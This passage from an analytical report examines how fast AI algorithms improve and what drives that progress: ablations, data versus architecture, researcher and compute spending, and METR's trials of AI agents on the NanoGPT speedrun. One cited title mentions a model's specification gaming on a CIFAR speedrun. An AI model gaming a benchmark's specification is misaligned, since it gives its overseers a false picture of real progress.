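| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to reach a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5×–64× |
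| Compute to reach a given time horizon | 3.5× | 2×–37× |
| Compute to reach a given benchmark score | 6× | 2×–50× |
| All training compute, including later stages (Ho's judgement) | 10× | 2×–50× |
| Compute to match an existing model | 16× | 2×–200× (around a guess of 20×) |

A developer trying to extend the frontier should ignore the last row, which is more useful for predicting how soon rivals will follow. The other rows don't settle whether algorithms or compute contributed more, because the answer depends on the size of the efficiency gain. If training compute grows 5× a year, a 3× annual gain in efficiency accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale, and a 10× gain accounts for 59%.

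### Testing the algorithms themselves

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They rebuilt and tested older methods, so their results don't depend on what developers chose to do at the time.

The first experiments were ablations, which undid one improvement at a time in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The reductions below are in the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, with the learning rate retuned after each change.

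| Improvement | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's calculation, not after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, in place of simple gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each processing unit | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale numbers | 1.09× |
| A better learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

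These savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicts a combined saving of 3.55×, but reversing all four together showed a saving of only 1.33×. For the full move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted saving was 21.7× and the measured saving was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one modern part makes that part look more valuable than it was when first added. A developer that multiplies gains from separate tests will overestimate what its research has achieved.

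Other papers' estimates for sparse models, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens bring the total to about 76-fold, still about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold figure.

The team then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted a power law to the avoidable part of the loss, which fell as T^−0.067 for the LSTM and T^−0.093 for the modern Transformer. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of −0.089, so the later tweaks had hardly changed the slope.

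Ten times more compute therefore removes 14% of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of a Transformer's. The difference compounds. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Compute saving | Share of the total (in logarithms) |
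|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Balancing parameters and data as Hoffmann's team recommended, not Kaplan's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total. "Everything else" includes a 2× allowance, taken from other papers, for sparse models, which leaves very little for the many small improvements after 2017. The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year, and the 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large. Better data could explain some of the remaining gap, as could inventions the team didn't test.

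The 3.7× figure was calculated by assuming that developers had been following Kaplan's advice and using the Hoffmann coefficients as first published. The corrected coefficients give about 2.4×. The total stays the same because the team worked backwards from the measured performance of a well-balanced Transformer, so the change of architecture accounts for more of it.

The main weakness is the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The two changes still account for most of the gain across that range. Researchers also know far more about tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But an earlier study of speech models also found that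 Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did.

At a fixed 10^16 operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware over ten years. A small laboratory and a large one could therefore have used the same inventions and had very different returns on them.

### Gains that depend on scale

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion by reviewing the literature and running small tests. He divides advances into compute-independent ones, which help even small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5× on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. The literature suggested a gain of 10× to 50× for the Transformer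 at large scale.

His classification is less reliable than a scaling experiment because he tested only one model size and relied on published work for the rest. One of the three advances, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so the 3.5× isn't purely a gain in algorithmic efficiency as defined here.

Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, is a better example of his distinction. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, and its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew. The reverse also happens. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

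Gundlach and colleagues may have understated scale dependence by assigning sparse models a constant 2× advantage over dense models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies, one estimating the advantage at 7× with 10^22 operations and the other at 20× with 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the advantage grows with compute.

### What this does to the comparison with compute

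Scale dependence can make a measured rate of algorithmic progress misleading even if every measurement is accurate. Cunningham and colleagues show why with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T. Suppose researchers make one discovery that raises A to 1,000, then invent nothing more. Training compute, T, starts at 10 and grows fivefold a year.

| Year | T | A | Capability | Measured efficiency (capability ÷ T) |
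|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 2 | 250 | 1,000 | 62,500 | 250 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 1,000 | 6,250,000 | 1,000 |

The developer could have closed its research department in year 0 without losing anything until year 3. Calculating the residual would nevertheless suggest that algorithms had improved fivefold a year until year 2 and that research had contributed half of all progress. In the first three rows, a 1% increase in compute raises capability by 2%, while a 1% improvement in algorithms has no effect. Compute and algorithms each have an elasticity of 1, as the standard formula assumes, only when compute overtakes A.

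Once A and T are equal, the return on better algorithms falls to zero unless the developer is also buying more compute.

Real algorithms are less extreme, since the Transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny models, but Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect when they measure progress against different baselines. A series of ever-larger sparse Transformers, all using the same design, becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, while its advantage over dense Transformers stays at 2×. Measured efficiency can therefore grow by 63% a year without any new inventions.

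Research and compute are complements here. The move to Transformers raised the return on compute, so each tenfold increase in compute now removes 19% of the avoidable loss, up from 14%. Growth in compute also raised the return on inventing the Transformer.

### Would researchers adapt to scarce compute?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found large-scale methods because compute was growing, an example of what economists call directed technical change. If so, researchers might find better small-scale methods if compute stopped growing, and the record might understate what research could achieve without that growth.

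Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, GPT-2 is very small by current standards, faster code can also reduce training time, and methods tuned to a single target may not help elsewhere.

DeepSeek may be another case in which a shortage of compute encouraged a developer to find more efficient methods. Export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and Josephson notes that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But the most important of DeepSeek's methods, including its sparse design, work best at large scale, and V3 has 671 billion parameters. These methods are evidence that a developer can adapt to having less compute than its rivals, which is easier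 than adapting when nobody's compute grows.

Compute also makes good algorithms easier to recognise. Forethought considers a case in which nobody had discovered the Transformer. With today's compute, even a poor implementation might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, so someone would notice, whereas at small scale it might lose to a well-tuned LSTM. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that even a small experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal gains that depend on scale.

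Forethought argues that scale dependence could lead a forecaster to expect either slower or faster progress with fixed compute. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests future progress would be too. But if each new level of compute makes different algorithms worthwhile, it is hard to infer from the past how many remain undiscovered at a level nobody has reached. The historical record doesn't show which expectation is right, because frontier compute grew throughout the period.

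### Better algorithms or better data?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, the methods behind them would have become about a million times more efficient, but Ho finds the two designs too similar for that to be plausible. Scale dependence could explain the discrepancy, as could better training data, which the residual doesn't separate from better algorithms.

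In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data explains most of the recent gains. He compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training methods but does far better on benchmarks. Developers trained earlier models mostly on uncurated web pages. For later models, they added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering data that resembled the tasks they wanted the models to do. They also paid experts to write problems and worked solutions. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenues of around $1 billion.

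Part of this gain is a change in what models are good at. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, knowledge that no benchmark measures. He acknowledges that he is relying mainly on experience, and proposes checking his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

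The lead for data is less secure than the separate gains of 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes suggest. Multiplied together, they would give 44×, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both gave only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, data contributes more whichever improvement is added first, but by very different margins. Adding better data first gives 12.0× and leaves only 1.25× for better recipes, while adding better recipes first gives 3.7× and leaves about 4× for better data. Patel and Han, however, consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

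Their models were also small, which probably made better data look more valuable. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb a lot of it and may run short of text if the developer filters too strictly. Forethought cites work suggesting that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han think better recipes mattered most for making very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory, a benefit that an experiment at 10^19 operations can't detect.

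Gundlach and colleagues explain all but a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain without invoking better data, which seems to leave little room for it. They also cite a comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although a tenfold gain was claimed for the best new one. But their work covers pretraining loss up to 2023, while Millidge is mainly concerned with benchmark scores since 2022. Training on thousands of mathematics problems does little to improve a model's predictions of ordinary web text. A change of architecture could therefore explain most of the earlier fall in loss, while better data could explain most of the later rise in scores.

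Ho believes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms are both part of the explanation. He notes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

If much of the residual is data, some of the apparent return on ideas is a return on buying and cleaning data. Those returns may not last, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited. Cunningham and colleagues likewise describe filtering pretraining data as a one-time boost, but think that developers could keep expanding the supply of data for later training stages, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the work.

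## What company spending shows about researchers and compute

Scaling experiments and the historical record measure what research achieved, but not how much researchers and experimental compute each contributed. Company accounts can help because they record what developers paid for both. If a developer divides its budget well, its spending shares show the relative elasticities of the two.

However, a budget reflects what managers believed when they set it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), based on interviews with ten current and former employees, reports that OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits, and those working on other kinds of model often got none, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this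 account and said long-term research still took most of the company's compute. Executives chose the split in either case, and the projects they refused may still have had high returns.

Shortages also distort the shares. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on compute at $2 per chip-hour and $1 billion on researchers. If it could buy as much of each as it liked, the elasticity of compute would be four times that of researchers. But if suppliers have no more chips to rent, and another chip-hour would be worth $4 to the company, the true ratio is eight to one. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes demand for models as growing faster than computing capacity.

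Compute can move quickly between uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI tracked fell by 59%, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, though the figures don't show how much less valuable those uses were.

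### Experiments and final training runs

Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 depends on some guesswork. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If it were three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for about 8% of it.

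Most of the spending on final runs went into GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, with a low of $130 million and a high of $1.2 billion.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

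These are shares of money, and the shares of arithmetic operations probably differ. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

Denain and Wu also considered whether developers behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what worked elsewhere and skip some experiments. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for use in training, fits this prediction. Z.ai doesn't, and estimates for only three companies, with wide error margins, are too few to test the idea.

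The one-period rule implies an implausibly high return on experiments when applied to OpenAI's split. With an elasticity of 1 for training compute, spending nine times as much on experiments as on final runs would be optimal only if 1% more experimental compute made algorithms 9% more efficient. OpenAI probably spends this much because experiments improve many later models as well as the current one. The nine tenths also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released, so not all of it goes toward finding better algorithms.

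### People, chips and AI agents

Few companies disclose what they spend on staff. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's spending in the first three quarters of 2025 at $48 million on staff and $142 million on research and development compute, and Z.ai's in the first half at $72 million on staff and $183 million on compute. If we subtract the cost of final training runs using Denain and Wu's percentages, the remaining compute is about 70% of combined spending on compute and staff at both companies. That suggests an elasticity of research effort with respect to experimental compute of about 0.7, or somewhat more, since the staff costs include people who do no research. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from inference.

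A survey at OpenAI provides a rough check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to the September report, described what research staff would trade to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The survey covered 101 people, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the two losses are equally bad and research effort follows the Cobb-Douglas form, then

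0.7^g = 0.6^(1−g),

and the elasticity of compute, g, is about 0.59. This is a calculation from two medians of stated opinion, so it is only weak support for the figure from the accounts.

Coding agents do researchers' work but run on the company's chips, so spending on people is harder to separate from spending on compute. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT‑5.6*, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. The company cautions that such figures do not measure research progress on their own. OpenAI presumably shifted compute to agents because it expected them to make better use of it than other research would. But the agents were also improving, so the return on giving them compute may have been much lower six months earlier.

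By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of agent time a day, at customer prices. Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, which is comparable to a researcher's pay. Counting this spending as compute raises compute's share of the research budget, even though the company is using the money to buy labour.

### Two opposite estimates of sigma

One year's accounts can't reveal sigma, the elasticity of substitution, because it describes how the mix of inputs changes when prices do. Whitfill and Wu therefore collected data on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They assumed that AI itself did no research in this period and that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff, L, and experimental compute, E. This implies

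ln(E/L) = constant + sigma × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

They fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the ranges of years they list add up to only 25. They gave each company its own constant. The slope of the line is the estimate of sigma.

Much of the data is approximate. Headcounts include all staff, not just researchers. Pay comes from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where those exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for their speed. Whitfill and Wu estimated experimental compute as a third of each company's training compute in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

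The estimate of sigma was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. At that value, a tenfold rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 380 times as much compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then defined the compute input differently. As frontier models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The relevant input would then be the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a company can run, which is proportional to experimental compute divided by training compute. With this definition, they estimated sigma at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sigma of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra frontier-scale experiments.

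The answer changes because frontier-scale experiments became more expensive while compute became cheaper. Suppose that, relative to wages, an arithmetic operation becomes ten times cheaper, while frontier training runs use 1,000 times as many operations. A frontier-scale experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages. Suppose also that compute's share of the research budget rises from 50% to 80%. The same accounts then give two values of sigma, depending on how the input is defined. If the input is raw compute, the company has spent a larger share on something that became cheaper, as happens with substitutes, and sigma is 1.6. If the input is frontier-scale experiments, the company has spent a larger share on something that became more expensive, as happens with complements, and sigma is 0.7.

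Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| Sample or method | Sigma, raw compute | Sigma, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
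| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but this overstates how well the raw-compute version holds up. Changing how they calculate compute prices lowers its sigma to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

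### Objections to the estimates

Four companies are very few for a regression like this, and two of them contribute most of the data. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. An advance that makes researchers more productive could raise their pay and let each of them use more compute, which would look like substitution in the regression. The last row of the table uses general wages for skilled work where each company is based, in an attempt to address this problem.

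The model also treats all researchers as alike. A company could not hire people who think ten times faster than its best scientists, so its past choices are little evidence of what such researchers could do with a fixed amount of compute. This matters when applying the result to AI researchers.

The assumption that experimental compute is always a third of training compute is a particular problem for the frontier-scale version. It fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments at the same level for every company and year, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason. They also argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, yet it does. But adding it puts any error in a year's training compute on both sides of the equation,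 which would lower the estimate of sigma even if raw compute were the right input.

Epoch AI's ratio of about nine to one for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that one third is far too low. An error would affect the slope only if it changed over time, and nobody knows how the ratio changed over the decade.

The raw-compute estimate also needs correcting if better algorithms make experiments cheaper to run, because the effective price of compute then fell faster than chip prices. The correction moves sigma towards 1 without crossing it. For example, if algorithms improved as fast as compute became cheaper relative to wages, the estimate would fall from 2.58 to 1.79.

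More fundamentally, companies may not choose the cheapest mix at all. One commenter on an early version of the work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. That would give researchers about 2.5 times the elasticity of compute, yet Anthropic seemed to spend only 0.28 times as much on researchers as on compute, a ninefold discrepancy. The guess may be wrong, but companies may also be unable to train and manage new staff quickly enough, or they may buy chips early because they expect to need them for customers.

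### Is compute a tight limit on research?

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Tom Davidson debated online whether a shortage of compute would hold back a much larger research workforce. Davidson had considered a formula with a sigma of about 0.7. At that value, if people and compute start with equal elasticities, even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise research effort less than sixfold.

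Greenblatt objected that the formula doesn't fit history. By his estimate, the compute available for experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, while the number of people working on frontier AI had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs had equal elasticities at the start and sigma were 0.7, the elasticity of compute would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.02 or less. Labour would then be the bottleneck and developers would have little use for more chips, yet they keep buying them. The formula could fit this history only if compute was so scarce at the start that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing.

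Davidson accepted this as an argument against the simple formula and revised his lower limit for sigma to about 0.83. But he thought the argument was much weaker if the input was near-frontier experiments. Training runs had grown at least as fast as the compute for experiments, so the number of such experiments a laboratory could run had probably stayed the same or fallen slightly. He guessed that labour, adjusted for quality and duplicated work, had grown only about tenfold. With a sigma of 0.7, experiments would now have an elasticity of about 0.7 and labour about 0.3. Compute would limit progress more than before, but adding researchers would still help.

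Much therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. Greenblatt points out that the inventors of the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all tested their ideas with about 10^19 operations or less, around a ten-millionth of a current frontier run. If small tests are usually enough, raw compute is the better measure of the input, and the case for a tight limit is weaker. But these advances were unusually large and probably easier to spot at small scale than most.

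Greenblatt also proposed a thought experiment about a company with OpenAI's compute, whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would progress ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the level OpenAI has reached. Davidson replied that these researchers might not be able to use all their chips, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more, which suggests that compute already limits them. But he considered the thought experiment the best argument against the near-frontier version, because even slow researchers could use extra compute to search automatically through many designs.

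Greenblatt still thinks compute matters. He estimates that cutting it fivefold, with the same researchers, would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress. This assumes the Cobb-Douglas form with an exponent of about 0.5 on compute, which gives a slowdown of 5^0.5, or about 2.2 times. The exponent is a judgement, and a survey-based figure of 0.43 gives a slowdown of 2.0 times. If AI systems did all the research, he expects the same cut would slow progress about 3.5-fold, because it would reduce the number of AI researchers as well as experiments.

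The choice of sigma matters much less for a cut of this size than for a 100-fold increase in researchers with fixed compute. Starting from equal elasticities, the cut would reduce research effort by a factor of 3 with a sigma of 0.5 and by a factor of 1.9 with a sigma of 2.

### What very high pay implies

AI companies pay a few researchers very large sums. One participant in the same debate thought pay at Meta had come within a factor of ten of its compute spending. The simplest reading is that research has high returns, because a company that pays someone $20 million a year should expect at least as much from that person as from another $20 million of compute.

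Even then, the high return may apply only to the best researchers. If ten people at $2 million each would achieve as much as one at $20 million, companies would have little reason to pay one person that much. They have kept their research teams fairly small, which suggests that researchers differ greatly in what they contribute and that another average researcher adds much less.

High pay could also reflect the value of being ahead. A developer with a slightly better model can charge high prices until its rivals catch up. Suppose the first company to reach the next level of capability earns an extra $10 billion, and hiring one researcher raises a company's chance of being first by one percentage point. That researcher is worth $100 million to the company, even if they speed up its research by much less than 1%. Pay could therefore be very high even if the returns on research are modest.

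The same prize also makes compute more valuable. If $100 million of chips would raise the chance of winning by two percentage points, the company should buy the chips first. The relevant evidence on marginal returns is therefore researchers' pay relative to compute spending, and a few very large salaries have a limited effect on that ratio. Fifty researchers at $20 million each would cost $1 billion, about a quarter of what Anthropic expected to spend on research and development compute in 2025.

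A star researcher's pay is also weak evidence of the return on enlarging the research staff. A company can usually order more chips, but it can't hire a second copy of the same person, so rivals bid until the pay approaches what that particular researcher is worth to them. A famous researcher may also help to attract investors. And companies pay researchers largely in shares, so a package that looks enormous today may have been worth far less when the company agreed to it.

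## Trials and surveys of what research effort buys

The most direct way to measure the return on research is to vary the effort put into a fixed problem and record the progress. In July 2026, METR did this with AI agents and compared the results with an estimate for people.

### The price of a faster training run

The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes in April 2026, over 82 records. Contestants can change the architecture, the training method or the code, so the work resembles small-scale pretraining research. The contest produced Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters, which has since helped to train a model with a trillion parameters.

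METR first estimated what human progress costs. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records, which together brought a 9.8% improvement, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then multiplied the results by 1.58 because the model's estimates for those six records were too low. This gave 16 hours per 1% improvement since early 2025, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

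The true effort is probably higher than this figure. One contributor reported spending about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That would add 28 hours to each of the person's 18 records, which is more than the six records took on average. The figure also leaves out the work behind published ideas that contestants borrowed. According to the language model's estimates, an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as a borrowed one.

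The cost of each 1% improvement hardly changed as the NanoGPT record fell from three minutes to one and a half. Algorithmic efficiency doubled without ideas getting harder to find, which implies a beta of about zero. Under GATE's default settings, keeping the same pace after such a doubling would take 4.9 times the spending. METR doubts that the NanoGPT result would hold over a wider range.

One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contributor with 18 records spent about $3,000 on chips in total, or $167 a record, while a typical record took $3,600 of labour. Compute was less than 5% of the cost, compared with about 70% in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments are very cheap when a training run lasts two minutes, so these returns may not carry over to research that needs large experiments.

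### Where the agents' curve flattens

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had up to $10,000 to spend over five days and 32 H100 chips for experiments. The experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when re-tested, but Anthropic's Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%.

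An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person would have made the same progress. METR's estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and it recalculated the two highest with different assumptions about the human cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the speed-up the agent had reached by then, so the check also traces the agents' curves:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Speed-up by then | GPT-5.5: horizon | Speed-up by then |
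|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

After the first $3,300, Opus 4.8 gained only another 0.12 points, at more than $50,000 per 1%. Paying a person would have been cheaper at that stage, even if human progress cost four times METR's estimate. The horizon doesn't show this because it compares total progress, not marginal returns. A developer should switch from agents to people earlier, as soon as the next dollar would buy more progress from a person.

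The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas, and those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of feeding text to the chips, which the model found by timing the steps in its own logs. One rejected idea froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the contest's target, which made it too specific to that target. Most of the agents' other changes were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer thought less useful for other models.

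METR believes that a more efficient set-up would have cut the agents' costs without raising the level at which they got stuck. Other features of the test could bias the result in either direction. The starting code already contained an improvement made by an AI system, which left less for the agents to find, but the agents' developers may have trained them on this contest.

### The apple-picking model

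Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, had already proposed an explanation for curves of this shape. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly, while an agent picks quickly but reaches only the low branches. The share of apples left is

q × e^(−hx − az) + (1 − q) × e^(−hx),

where q is the share within the agent's reach, x is spending on people, z is spending on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples.

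Suppose an agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do (h is 0.1 and a is 1, with spending in thousands of dollars). The first $1,350 spent on the agent collects 22% of all the apples, which would cost about $2,500 with people. At that point, the next dollar collects the same amount whether it is spent on the agent or on people. Another $1,350 would collect a further 10% of all the apples if spent on people but only 6% if spent on the agent, so doubling the spending on the agent less than doubles the gain.

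Once the developer switches back, people remove the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar as before. Each new AI model therefore brings a one-time jump in progress. In the more usual models of AI progress, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress.

The model would be wrong if an agent's later runs on the same code found as much improvement as its first, or if agents kept up with people at large budgets. It also implies that an agent's performance relative to people depends on how much work agents, but not people, have already put into the code. Starting agents from older records could test this. METR tried it with a record from November 2024 but had to discard the results because the AI models appeared to remember improvements that contestants had made since.

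The flattening in METR's runs is only weak support for Cunningham and Shetty's account, since almost any search has diminishing returns. A stronger test would be to give people the agents' final code and see whether they could keep improving it at a cost of $2,500 per 1%. The overall pace of AI progress is a poor test, because Cunningham and Shetty expect frequent model releases to make the separate jumps look like a smooth trend.

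Results from newer models fit the idea that more capable models can find improvements that weaker ones miss. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest with a small image-recognition network. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best existing solution. Starting from an older one, they gained mostly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Anthropic's later model Fable did improve on the best solution. If more capable models keep arriving every few months, the jumps could add up to something that looks much like a lasting acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

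### How much AI helps researchers

METR's agents worked alone, but most researchers use AI as an assistant. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

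*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, argues against drawing strong conclusions from one trial. If results varied between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials, a repeat could plausibly find anything from a 55% cut in working time to a 193% increase. The reanalysis puts the probability of a true slowdown at 66–79%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, at a lower rate of pay. By then many developers relied on AI, which gave them good reason to avoid a trial that could forbid it, or to hold back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. Either choice removes from the data the cases in which AI helps most. In February 2026, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. It is now changing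 the trial's design.

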